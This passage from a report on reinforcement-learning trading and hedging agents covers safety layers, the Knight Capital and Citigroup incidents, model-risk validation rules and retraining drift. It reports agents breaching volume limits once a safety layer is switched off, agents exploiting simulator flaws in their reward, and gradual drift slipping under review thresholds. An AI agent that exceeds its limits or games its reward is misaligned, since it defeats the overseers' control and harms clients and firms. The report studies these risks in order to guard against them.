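| SPY, 2020, 3% above | 23 | QLBS | Stochastic volatility (96%) |
| SPY, 2025, at forward | 62 | Black-Scholes | Jump-diffusion (53%) |
| SPY, 2025, 3% above | 62 | Jump-diffusion | RLOP (55%) |
| XOP, 2020, at forward | 23 | RLOP | RLOP (96%) |
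| XOP, 2020, 3% above | 23 | RLOP | RLOP (78%) |
| XOP, 2025, at forward | 57 | QLBS | RLOP (39%) |
| XOP, 2025, 3% above | 57 | QLBS | RLOP (33%) |

RLOP had the lowest shortfall probability in six of the eight slices but the lowest ES in only two, both on XOP during the crash. QLBS had the lowest ES in three, and a standard model had it in the other three.

Frequency and severity can rank policies differently because shortfall probability counts a one-cent loss the same as a $20 loss. Policy B from the previous section loses money on 1% of days and policy A on 48%, yet B has the higher ES. Something similar can happen when an agent trades less. The small savings on costs turn some small losses into small profits, but a looser hedge can do worse when the price moves a long way. *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging* (2026), an earlier study of the same two methods, has an example from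 56-day calls on SPY in 2025. RLOP had lower average trading costs than Black-Scholes (4.77 against 5.70) and lost money on fewer days (24% against 46%), but its typical hedging error was larger (9.47 against 8.09).

Hu and colleagues describe RLOP's objective as reducing shortfall probability. But the reward they define penalises surpluses as well as shortfalls in the portfolio relative to the option's payout, so the low loss frequency seems to be a by-product of training, not its target.

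The samples are also very small. The worst 5% of a 23-day sample is about one day, and of a 62-day sample about three. Calls sold on consecutive days share most of the same price path, so a quarter contains only a few independent 28-day periods. The result on loss frequency is weaker at other maturities. RLOP had the lowest shortfall probability in three of eight slices for 14-day options, including a four-way tie, and in three of eight for 56-day options. The study's most convincing result is RLOP's low ES on XOP during the crash, which held at all three maturities.

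Even there, the method with the lowest ES can exceed a desk's limit. For XOP calls at the forward price in early 2020, RLOP had the lowest ES of the five methods, at $0.69 a share, so all five would have exceeded a limit of $0.50.

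## Can limits be enforced outside the policy?

A firm can check every action an agent proposes before it takes effect, rather than rely on training to keep the agent within its limits. Researchers call the component that does this a safety layer. It sits between the policy and the market and consists of ordinary code that people can read. The simplest kind blocks forbidden orders, like the pre-trade controls that regulators already require. Another kind replaces a forbidden order with the nearest permitted one, which researchers call action projection or shielding. If an agent keeps proposing sell orders slightly over the limit, it will sell nothing when the layer blocks them, but nearly the amount it proposed when the layer trims them.

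### One order, checked by hand

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, built a layer of the second kind for an agent that sells shares on two exchanges. Each minute, the agent proposes a quantity and a lowest acceptable price for each exchange. With a 10% volume cap and a 0.5% price margin, the layer applies these rules:

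permitted quantity = the smaller of the proposed quantity and 10% of the exchange's recent volume

permitted price = the higher of the proposed price and 99.5% of the best bid

The best bid is the highest price that any buyer is currently offering. Here is one invented minute:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent volume | 6,000 shares | 4,000 shares |
| Best bid | $49.98 | $49.97 |
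| Agent's proposal | 900 shares at $49.60 or better | 300 shares at $49.95 or better |
| Volume ceiling | 600 shares | 400 shares |
| Price floor, rounded up to a cent | $49.74 | $49.73 |
| Order sent | 600 shares at $49.74 or better | 300 shares at $49.95 or better |

The layer changes both parts of the first order and leaves the second alone. The 300 shares the layer removed stay with the agent. Exchange B had room for another 100, but the layer treats each exchange separately and doesn't move shares between them.

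The 600 shares are 10% of recent volume, but they may be a different percentage of future volume. If only 3,000 shares trade on exchange A during the next minute, the agent's 600 will make up 20% of the total. A layer can guarantee only limits on quantities that are known when it acts, such as the size of an order. For other limits, its reliability depends on the accuracy of an estimate.

### What the layer cost in simulation

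Borjigin and He tested their design in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator in which many programmed traders interact. Their version had two market makers, 1,000 traders that placed random orders, 100 that traded on value and 10 that followed trends. The agent had 390 minutes to sell 100,000 shares. It trained for 4,000 simulated days with the layer switched on. Borjigin and He then compared it with other strategies on 100 new days. Costs are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the order's value at the starting price.

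| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with the layer | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| RL without the layer | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Volume-weighted schedule | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Even schedule | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The layer added an average of $50 to the cost of a $5 million order, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training penalties were no substitute for the layer. The agent without it had also trained with penalties for breaking the limits, yet it still broke them 1.7 times a day, or about 425 times a year at one order a day.

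The layer cost more when the limit was tight. With a cap of 5% of volume, the average cost rose to about 3.5 basis points, and with a cap of 50% it fell only to about 1.85. In a market with half as many market makers and random traders, the agent with the layer paid about 3.1 basis points and the one without it about 3.0.

Some of the paper's other conclusions are stronger than its results. Borjigin and He report that their agent had a lower variance than the benchmark schedules, but both schedules had a lower standard deviation. When they lengthened the network delay to half a second, the agent's cost rose to about 2.55 basis points, worse than the volume-weighted schedule's 2.4, yet they describe the agent as still clearly ahead. That schedule did have an unfair advantage, since it had the day's volume pattern beforehand. They also list no breaches for a strategy that sold everything at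 once and took nearly all the volume, which can't be right under a 10% cap. These mistakes don't undermine the main result, but the agent trained and competed in the same simulator, so its lead over the schedules may not carry over to a real market.

The design also includes a compliance record that an outsider could check. At the end of each day, the firm would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that every order in the day's log obeyed the volume and price rules. A client could verify the proof instantly without learning anything else about how the firm trades. Borjigin and He did not generate any proofs. They checked the logs in the usual way, passed them to a mock verifier, and estimated that a real proof would take between a few seconds and a minute. A proof would also show only that the logged orders obeyed the rules, so somebody would still have to confirm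 that the log matches the orders the exchanges received. Supervisors can already demand a firm's order records, so the proof would probably be more useful to clients, who usually can't.

### When no trade is permitted

A selling agent can always obey a volume cap by selling nothing, but it may then miss its deadline. Borjigin and He did not test that case, but they suggest an emergency override with human approval. Limits are harder to enforce in hedging because the bank's exposure changes even when the agent does nothing.

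Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, designed a layer for an agent that hedges options on the S&P 500 and on its volatility. The policy trains to reduce expected shortfall (ES), and the layer then corrects each trade by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. For a single instrument, with p as the proposed trade and u as the corrected one, the layer minimises:

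½ × H × (u − p)² + c × u + ρ × slack

The first term keeps the corrected trade close to the proposal. The second represents trading costs and shifts the trade by c ÷ H even if the proposal was already permitted. The third heavily penalizes exceeding certain limits, so the layer exceeds them only as a last resort.

The corrected trade must also satisfy several constraints. It has to keep the hedge within a set distance of its target, stay below a maximum size, not differ too much from the previous trade, and agree in direction with a group of trading signals. For limits such as leverage or drawdown, Zhang uses a control barrier, a technique from robotics and other engineering:

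room left after the trade ≥ (1 − k) × room left now

Suppose a desk may hold at most 1,000 shares, already holds 800, and sets k at 0.5. It has room for 200 more shares and must leave room for at least 100 after the next trade, so if the agent proposes to buy 150, the layer cuts the order to 100. At the following step the agent may buy only 50, so it can approach the limit only more and more slowly.

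Exposure changes with the market as well as with the agent's trades, so the layer needs a safety margin to enforce a limit on it. If the limit leaves room for 100 more shares, but price moves before the next trade could use up 30 shares' worth of that room, the layer permits a purchase of only 70. Zhang proves that the agent then never crosses the limit, provided that a permitted trade exists at every step and that no market move exceeds the assumed maximum. A crash could easily exceed that maximum.

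The first condition can fail too. Suppose the hedging target jumps to 5,000 shares and the hedge must stay within 500 shares of it. The agent holds 3,000 shares and may buy at most 1,000 at a time. It would have to buy at least 1,500 to get close enough, so no trade satisfies both constraints. Zhang's program has no solution in this case, because its slack term relaxes only the barrier limits.

Zhang's design treats this as an incident. It records the event, penalises the agent if it is still training, and switches to a simpler fallback. Staff are expected to find the cause within four hours. If the layer has a solution but needs slack several times in a row, the design shrinks the agent's trades and alerts the bank's model-risk staff. Zhang states that the layer doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold in these cases. A fallback that uses the same constraints would have no solution either,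 so the bank needs to decide beforehand which limit to relax. In the example, buying the permitted 1,000 shares is probably better than buying none.

Zhang tested the design in a synthetic market against a baseline that used only the quadratic program. The agent's worst losses were smaller and its typical results were similar. Zhang reports these differences in charts and a table of arrows, without numbers, and calls steps without a solution "rare" without giving a rate. The main result is that no breaches occurred whenever the program had a solution without slack, which is nearly true by definition. In a more informative test, Zhang kept the layer but trained the policy on average profit instead of ES. That agent respected its limits just as well but had larger worst losses, so keeping every trade within its limits was not enough to produce a low ES.

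For every trade it changes, the layer also logs which constraint applied, how tightly, and how far the final trade was from the proposal. A risk manager can use the log to see why the layer cut a trade from 150 shares to 100, but not why the policy proposed 150.

### Adding the layer to a finished policy

Zhang describes the layer as compatible with any policy without retraining. The limits do work with any policy, because the layer checks all trades in the same way. But a policy may perform worse if it isn't retrained, because it learned to choose its current trades partly based on later trades that the layer may now block.

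Suppose an agent trained without a volume cap has learned to wait for a good price, because it can always sell quickly near the close. Ten minutes before the end, it still has 30,000 shares and plans to sell them all, which would be 30% of the roughly 100,000 shares that will trade in that time. A new 10% cap lets it sell only 10,000, and the other 20,000 go into a forced sale at whatever price is available. Every order was within the limit, but the client gets a worse result than from a plain schedule. If the agent had trained with the cap, those forced sales would have lowered its reward and it would have learned to start earlier.

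The layer can also put the agent in situations it never met in training. An agent that always finished its sales by three o'clock in training has never held 40,000 shares at half past three, and may respond badly. If the layer blocks orders instead of trimming them, the agent may propose the same forbidden order every minute because its observations have barely changed. An agent with a memory can also go wrong if it remembers the orders it proposed instead of the orders the layer sent.

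Training with the layer on avoids most of this. Both studies did so, so neither measured how much harm a late addition does. A smaller problem is that the agent may come to rely on the layer. Borjigin and He tried to prevent this by also penalising forbidden proposals, but when they switched the layer off halfway through some days, the agent soon began to exceed its old limits. In one case it sold about 20% of a minute's volume. A firm therefore has to test the policy and the layer together, and test again when it changes a limit. ESMA lists risk thresholds among the changes that may call for retesting, which seems well justified for a learned policy.

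### Knight Capital: a limit that could not stop an order

The largest loss in the evidence on limits outside the policy involved conventional software. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, describes the sequence of events.

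Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, staff moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

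Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Customer orders sent to the eighth server then set off Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending new orders after the originals were complete. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time Knight stopped the program, it had turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

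The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would not have stopped them. Knight had a more relevant limit, a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts, and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The monitor also ran late when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not include orders still waiting in the market.

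Knight's other checks came before the program that failed. They ran on the 212 incoming orders, which were valid, and nothing compared those orders with the millions going out. A safety layer would have the same weakness if another program split or repeated orders after the layer approved them. The last check therefore has to come after all software that can create an order.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, under 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

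### Citigroup: limits set far above normal business

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday when most European markets were open, order limits at Citigroup's London trading company blocked most of a mistakenly large sell order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a trader who meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares typed the value into the field for the number of units. The system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

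| Stage | Effect |
|---|---|
| 08:56, warning screen | 711 warnings appear in one window, which shows 18 lines at a time. The trader overrides all those that allow it |
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stop $248 billion |
| Final confirmation screen | Shows a total of about $196 billion. The trader clicks "OK" |
| First checks in the trading system | Block seven more orders, leaving $189 billion for an algorithm to sell over the day |
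| Further checks during trading | Suspend 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 09:10 | The trader cancels the rest, after sales of $1.4 billion |

The controls and the cancellation together stopped 99.7% of the basket. The remaining 0.3% cost the firm $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

The most important control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket, which the New York desk had had since 2013. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, about 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell. The mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion a stock, so many of its orders passed. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the firm later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million. The FCA also found that Citigroup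 had loosened another control when markets became volatile early in the pandemic, and had not since checked whether the new setting was effective.

Human monitoring did not make up for these gaps. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its replacements did not react to 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team emailed the first team at 09:31, about twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

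The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The Bank of England put the total at £61.6 million.

This case did not involve a learned policy, but the same questions about how to set limits apply to one. A $2 billion limit may look prudent relative to a bank's total capital and still be useless on a desk that trades $58 million baskets. It is better to set the limit at a few times the agent's largest normal order. Emergency increases should expire unless someone renews them.

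### What an outer limit misses

Even well-set limits on individual orders or agents don't control some risks. Three agents on different desks might each hold $50 million of the same bank's shares and stay within their own limits, even though the firm never intended to hold $150 million. A check on a single order also can't show whether it is part of a manipulative pattern, because an offer that a trader means to cancel looks the same as an honest one when it arrives. And an agent can lose money steadily without breaking a limit. Under a daily loss limit of $1 million, an agent that loses $50,000 every day will lose $12.5 million in a year of 250 trading days.

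Defenders of outer controls, such as FMSB, can reply that firms have other tools for these cases. The American market access rule already requires a firm-wide threshold, and the SEC punished Knight partly for lacking one. Surveillance systems look for patterns across many orders. A limit on cumulative losses can stop an agent that is slowly losing money, and one of Knight's trading groups had roughly this kind of automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

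The reply is convincing for positions. A firm-wide ceiling of $100 million would stop the three agents if it counts unfilled orders and every desk's orders pass through it. But it also makes each agent's limits depend on what the others trade. If two desks have used up the ceiling, the third may be unable to make an essential hedge, and an agent trained alone will not have learned to handle that.

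The reply is weaker for steady losses, because results are noisy. Suppose a good agent earns $20,000 a day on average, a bad one loses $50,000, and both have daily results that are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $200,000. Neither is likely to lose $1 million in a day. If the firm stops any agent that has lost more than $1 million at the end of a 20-day month, it will stop the bad agent in half of all months and the good one in about 6%. A tighter limit catches the bad agent sooner but also stops the good one more often.

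Surveillance usually works after the event, and a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) evaluated compliance controls around trading agents in a simulated market. In 1,680 sessions, two language models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) were given legitimate tasks, either buying a set quantity or making a market, under different combinations of controls. The controls prevented the kind of alert that the models had triggered without them. *TradeGauntlet* nevertheless concluded from the study as a whole that an absence of alerts does not establish that an agent complies with the rules. In the market-making task, the stricter set of controls also reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%.

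## Can a policy that keeps learning be validated?

External limits cap the damage a policy can do, but they don't show that it does its job well. To know how its hedging agent will behave next month, a bank needs evidence about the policy itself. Bank supervisors treat this as a matter of model risk, the chance of a loss because a model is wrong or a sound one is used for the wrong purpose. They expect people who did not build the model to validate it by checking that it works as intended and finding out where it stops working. Validation can take weeks, and a policy that retrains every weekend may have changed several times before the validators finish.

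### What validators look for

Supervisors generally ask for evidence of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, continuing monitoring and independent challenge. For the agent that sells 100,000 shares in a day, a validator checking conceptual soundness would read the reward, the list of actions and the simulator's assumptions, and ask why λ is 0.1 and not 0.3. Outcomes analysis would compare the costs the simulator predicted with the costs the agent paid. Monitoring would mean repeating that comparison while the agent trades and checking for market conditions unlike those in training. Independent challenge means someone with enough expertise and standing can get the policy changed or stopped.

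Outcomes analysis is harder for a policy than for a VaR forecast, which a bank can check against the next day's loss. If an agent sells 2,000 shares, the validator has no correct answer to check that decision against, because nobody sees what would have happened if the agent had sold 5,000. The validator can only compare the agent's total results over many orders with a benchmark, such as a simple execution schedule.

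### The American guidance of April 2026

The current US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation at American banks since 2011. The agencies address it to banking organisations and expect it to matter most to those with over $30 billion in assets. It does not cover hedge funds or independent trading firms.

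The legal status of SR 26-2 is unusually weak. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote allows for possible action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from examiners' long-standing practice of treating the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. A bank that skips validation of its hedging agent therefore won't be criticised for that alone, but it could still face action if the omission amounts to an unsafe practice.

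Much of the agencies' guidance suits neural networks fairly well. They accept that, when assessing conceptual soundness, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating the underlying theory. No theory explains why a network's weights have the values they do, but it is easy to compare its hedges with those from Black-Scholes. Validation should generally come before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as limits on its use.

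The agencies also want banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including the risk from models that rely on the same data or assumptions. For example, a bank might use one price simulator both to train its RL hedging agent and to estimate the desk's VaR. If the simulator makes crashes too mild, the agent will take too much crash risk and the VaR estimate won't show it.

### Is a trading policy "agentic"?

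It is unclear whether SR 26-2 covers a learned trading policy. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", without defining "agentic", but confirm that the principles apply to other AI models.

Read literally, the definition of a model may cover some policies and leave out others, because it requires an estimate and an order to sell 2,000 shares is not one. Some RL methods train a network to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. QLBS, one of the two hedging methods in the study by Hu and colleagues, works this way. Other methods train a network to output a probability for each action. It would be odd to validate one kind of agent and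 not the other if both traded identically. A hedging network also serves the same purpose as a pricing model's delta, which banks have always treated as a model output. The simulator is a model under any reading of the definition because it estimates prices.

Whether a policy is agentic is harder to decide. It repeatedly observes the market, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of a goal, without anyone approving each step. RL researchers have called such systems agents for decades. If the agencies were concerned about autonomy, a market-making policy has more of it than many chatbots.

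On the other hand, the footnote mentions agentic AI alongside generative AI, and in 2026 "agentic AI" usually means a language model with access to tools, which is how ESMA defines it. The agencies' reason for the exclusion also fits language-model agents much better than RL agents. RL is not new, and an agent with six possible actions and a one-line reward is closer to a conventional optimiser than to an assistant that can browse the web.

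The narrow reading seems better, mainly because the broad one would give banks less guidance for a riskier use. Under the broad reading, the guidance would cover a network that recommends a hedge to a trader, but not the same network once the bank let it send the orders itself. A language-model agent is clearly out of scope on either reading. For anything out of scope, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

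### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

British banks face a broader definition of a model. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. Under SS1/23 a model's output may be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a bank would struggle to argue that a trading policy falls outside the definition because it produces actions rather than estimates. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to complex decision rules and algorithms that are not models but have a material effect on business decisions.

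Singapore's regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), went further with new guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They take effect in October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet some of the expectations. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists managing AI risks across the whole life cycle among the main expectations, along with clear accountability, control of suppliers' AI and effort in proportion to risk. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs more guidance, but does not exempt it in the meantime.

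The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's High-level Principles on AI, issued in 2019, call for banks to provide explainability that matches the importance of the application. The Digital Policy Office (2026) includes them in its list of sector guidelines. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) reported a new AI framework for banks from the authority in October, and the authority then published a discussion paper on agentic AI. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a published response, the discussion paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations, but proposes meaningful human oversight and traceability. The industry welcomed the paper, though smaller banks could find model governance difficult (Lai, 2026, *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*).

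| Guidance | Addressed to | Narrow RL policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Banking organisations, mainly those above $30 billion | Probably covered | Excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal models for capital | Almost certainly covered | Covered if it meets the broad definition of a model |
| Singapore, 2026 guidelines | All financial institutions | Covered from October 2027 | Covered, with more guidance possible |
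| Hong Kong, principles on AI | Banks | Covered | Covered, with a specific approach under discussion |

None of these texts tells a validator how much evidence is enough, and for trading policies the evidence is usually weaker than it looks.

### The best of a hundred worthless policies

Suppose a team trains 100 policies with no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, then tests them on the same year of data and keeps the best. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √T, so in a one-year test the 100 results scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the policies are independent, the best one will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average.

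| Worthless policies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one-year test | Best Sharpe ratio, four-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Suppose a team tests 100 trading policies for a year and picks the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. To keep the chance of being fooled down to 5% if all 100 are worthless, the team would have to reject any winner with a ratio below about 3.3. That would exclude a winner with a ratio of 2.5, which would delight most investors if it were genuine. A policy with a true ratio of 1, which would be a good one, exceeds 3.3 in only about 1% of years.

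RL makes it easy to run many trials without noticing. Srivastava and colleagues' reward has four weights, and a grid with five values for each would mean training 625 agents. Trying different random seeds, network sizes or inputs adds more. These agents resemble one another, so they count as fewer than 625 independent trials. If every pair of 100 worthless policies had a correlation of 0.75, the best would score about 1.25, compared with 2.5 if the policies were independent. A validator who sees only the winner still can't correct for the search, and should ask how many versions the team tried.

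The simplest protection is to reserve a year of data that nobody uses until the choice of policy is final. If the chosen policy has no skill, its expected Sharpe ratio in that year is zero. This test works only once, because if the team sees a poor result, adjusts the reward and tries again, the reserved year has become part of the search.

A bank can also estimate how unreliable its selection process is. In one procedure, the team cuts the test record into 16 blocks, picks the best policy on eight of them and checks where that policy ranks on the other eight. The team repeats this for all 12,870 ways to choose the eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen policy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight. If all the policies are worthless, it should be about 50%.

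Gort, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of overfitting for RL agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies. They discarded the agents with a high probability, then ran the rest on prices from May and June 2022, when the market crashed twice. The less overfitted agents earned higher returns than the more overfitted ones and a market index. This is encouraging, but an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of returns is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2.5.

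### When the simulator ignores the agent

Longer records don't help if the test gets prices wrong. Many strategy backtests replay recorded prices and assume that the agent could have traded any quantity at them. A common rule of thumb for what the replay leaves out is:

average price impact = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Suppose a share has daily volatility of 2% and daily volume of 10 million shares, and a policy's trades earn 0.05% each after the recorded costs. An order of 10,000 shares is 0.1% of daily volume, so its price impact is about 0.063% and the trade loses money. The policy breaks even at 6,250 shares and earns the most at around 2,800. But in the replay, profit rises in direct proportion to order size, so training increases the agent's order size to whatever limit its designers have set.

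A written strategy tested on the same replay would also look too good. Learning makes the error worse because training reinforces whatever the simulator rewards, including behavior that exploits its mistakes. If the replay fills every resting offer as soon as the price touches it, a market-making agent will learn to depend on fills that would go to other traders in a real queue. A simulator with reacting traders, like the one Borjigin and He used, avoids the crudest form of this error but relies on its designers' guesses about how traders react. The FCA found unsophisticated simulator tests even at specialist trading firms.

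A validator can at least check whether the policy stays profitable under different simulator assumptions, by doubling the assumed market impact or delaying every order by half a second. A policy that is profitable only at the original settings has probably learned to exploit them. Small live trades give better evidence, although it is hard to predict the impact of a 10,000-share order from that of a 500-share order.

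### Old evidence about a new market

Suppose the team gets all this right and tests a single policy, chosen in advance, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. The team needs about six years of data to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is above zero, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the team instead chose the policy as the best of 100, it needs about 17 years. If those 17 years end in December 2026, the earliest data come from a market in which many of today's competing algorithms did not exist and trading costs were different.

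The team has to choose between a precise answer about an old market and a vague one about the current market. Retraining on recent data is sensible because it lets the policy keep up with the market, but it leaves the validator with a new policy that has almost no record.

Hedging errors are easier to assess than trading profits because the same market move causes the loss on the option and the gain on the hedge, so most of the noise cancels. Zernikov's hedging agents still beat Black-Scholes on expected shortfall in each test year, although their training data ended two years earlier. This is some evidence that a hedging policy can go without retraining for a while. Two years without retraining is probably far too long for a market maker whose competitors change their programs every month.

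### What happens outside the strategy backtest

Published live results for narrow RL policies are scarce. More has been published on language-model agents, but the evidence is not much stronger. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 50 reported splitting their data so that the training period came before the test period. Controls for survivorship bias, which arises when a test includes only companies that still exist, were reported in 48, and 47 reported how the simulated orders were executed. Some studies may have done these things without reporting them, but a validator would not accept that omission from a bank.

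Language models have another advantage in backtests that they lose in live trading. Training text that runs to 2025 covers the bank failures of March 2023, so a test on 2023 prices partly measures what the model memorized. Splitting the market data by date doesn't remove this advantage.

In 2025, Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma retested language-model trading strategies on two decades of data covering more than 100 stocks. Earlier papers had used short periods and a few well-known companies, and the advantages they reported shrank sharply in the longer, broader test. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets, where they trailed an investor who bought and held the shares, and too aggressive in falling markets, where they lost heavily.

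The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures for about 17 days with $10,000 of real money and real fees. Two finished ahead, by roughly 22% and 5%, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%. Losses that large show that these agents took very large risks, but the ranking is almost no evidence of skill, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over 17 days is about 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all six.

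### Two per cent a week

The gradual drift that ESMA warns about can become very large when a bank retrains often. Suppose it retrains an agent every weekend and sends the new version for review only if average position size has changed by more than 5% since the previous week. Each retraining adds 2%. No update triggers a review, but after a year:

1.02⁵² = 2.8

The positions are 2.8 times as large as those the bank approved. If the desk's VaR starts at $400,000 and grows in proportion to the positions, it doesn't reach a $1 million limit until week 47.

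This can happen without any fault in the software. An agent that maximizes expected profit minus λ times variance holds a position proportional to 1 ÷ volatility². In a long calm spell, each week's new data might lower its estimate of volatility by 1%, which raises the best position by about 2%. Over a year the estimate falls by about 40%, which is a large but plausible decline after a crisis. The agent is following its reward correctly, and it will hold its largest position when the calm ends.

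MAS has been more relaxed about retraining than ESMA. Its 2024 review of practice at banks, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, gave fundamental changes to a model's architecture or training technique as examples of material changes, and noted that retraining on newer data may need only a check that the model still performs as expected. That makes sense for a fraud detector, whose accuracy staff can measure within days, but it is a poor rule for a trading policy. Larger positions earn more while markets stay calm, so a performance check would probably have passed all 52 versions of this agent.

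The same review describes banks that let some models update automatically, which they call "dynamic AI", under extra controls. The banks have to justify automatic updates and define what may change, for example allowing retraining on recent data but not a new architecture. They also set tighter alert thresholds and check data quality more. They keep versions of the weights, data and code so they can restore an earlier model.

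### Freezing, measuring and running in parallel

The most cautious remedy is to freeze the policy between approvals. Validators have then tested the same version that trades, and its live results accumulate instead of being spread over 52 policies. But the policy becomes outdated as the market changes. It can still react to new conditions through its inputs, so a frozen policy that observes current volatility will sell faster in a panic if it learned to do so in training.

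Xia and colleagues point out that memory and reflection can produce lasting adaptation even when an agent's architecture stays fixed, so freezing the weights of a language-model agent is not enough. An agent that writes "buying after bad earnings worked well" in its notes on Tuesday may trade differently on Wednesday with identical weights. The bank would also have to freeze or review the notes, prompt and tools, and stop the supplier from replacing the underlying model. MAS found banks adding contract terms that require suppliers to notify them of changes, because suppliers might not report changes they consider immaterial.

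If a bank wants weekly updates, measuring each version against the last approved one would trigger a review at the third update, when the difference reaches 6.1%. But if the reviewers approve that version as a small change and make it the new baseline, the changes can keep adding up. The agent would pass about 17 reviews in a year and finish almost as large. Reviewers therefore need to see the total change since the original approval, and someone has to set a limit on it.

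The choice of what to measure matters as much as the baseline. Checking average position size would miss a policy that doubles its positions only under stress. If stressed moments are 1% of the sample and positions there are normally about average, doubling them raises the overall average by only about 1%. A better test runs both versions of the policy through the same fixed set of market situations and scores the stressed ones separately, so the comparison doesn't depend on what the market did that week. The test takes minutes, so a bank can run it before every release.

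Running the old and new versions side by side can show whether an update is an improvement much sooner than looking at each record alone, but a week or even a quarter is too short. Suppose the new version has a Sharpe ratio 0.5 higher, the two have equal volatility, and their daily results have a correlation of 0.95. With the same error rates as before, the bank needs about two and a half years of parallel results to detect the improvement, compared with about 50 years if the results were independent.

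The new version usually runs in shadow, making decisions but sending no orders. A shadow run is safe and good at exposing crashes, odd behaviour and bad data. However, it doesn't show how the market would have responded to the orders, so its profits have the same flaw as those from a replay. An execution desk can do better by randomly assigning real orders to the old and new versions, but this is slow when results are noisy. In the example from the beginning, spreading the sale over a day cost $4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $60,000. Detecting a version that halves the cost would take around 22,000 orders.

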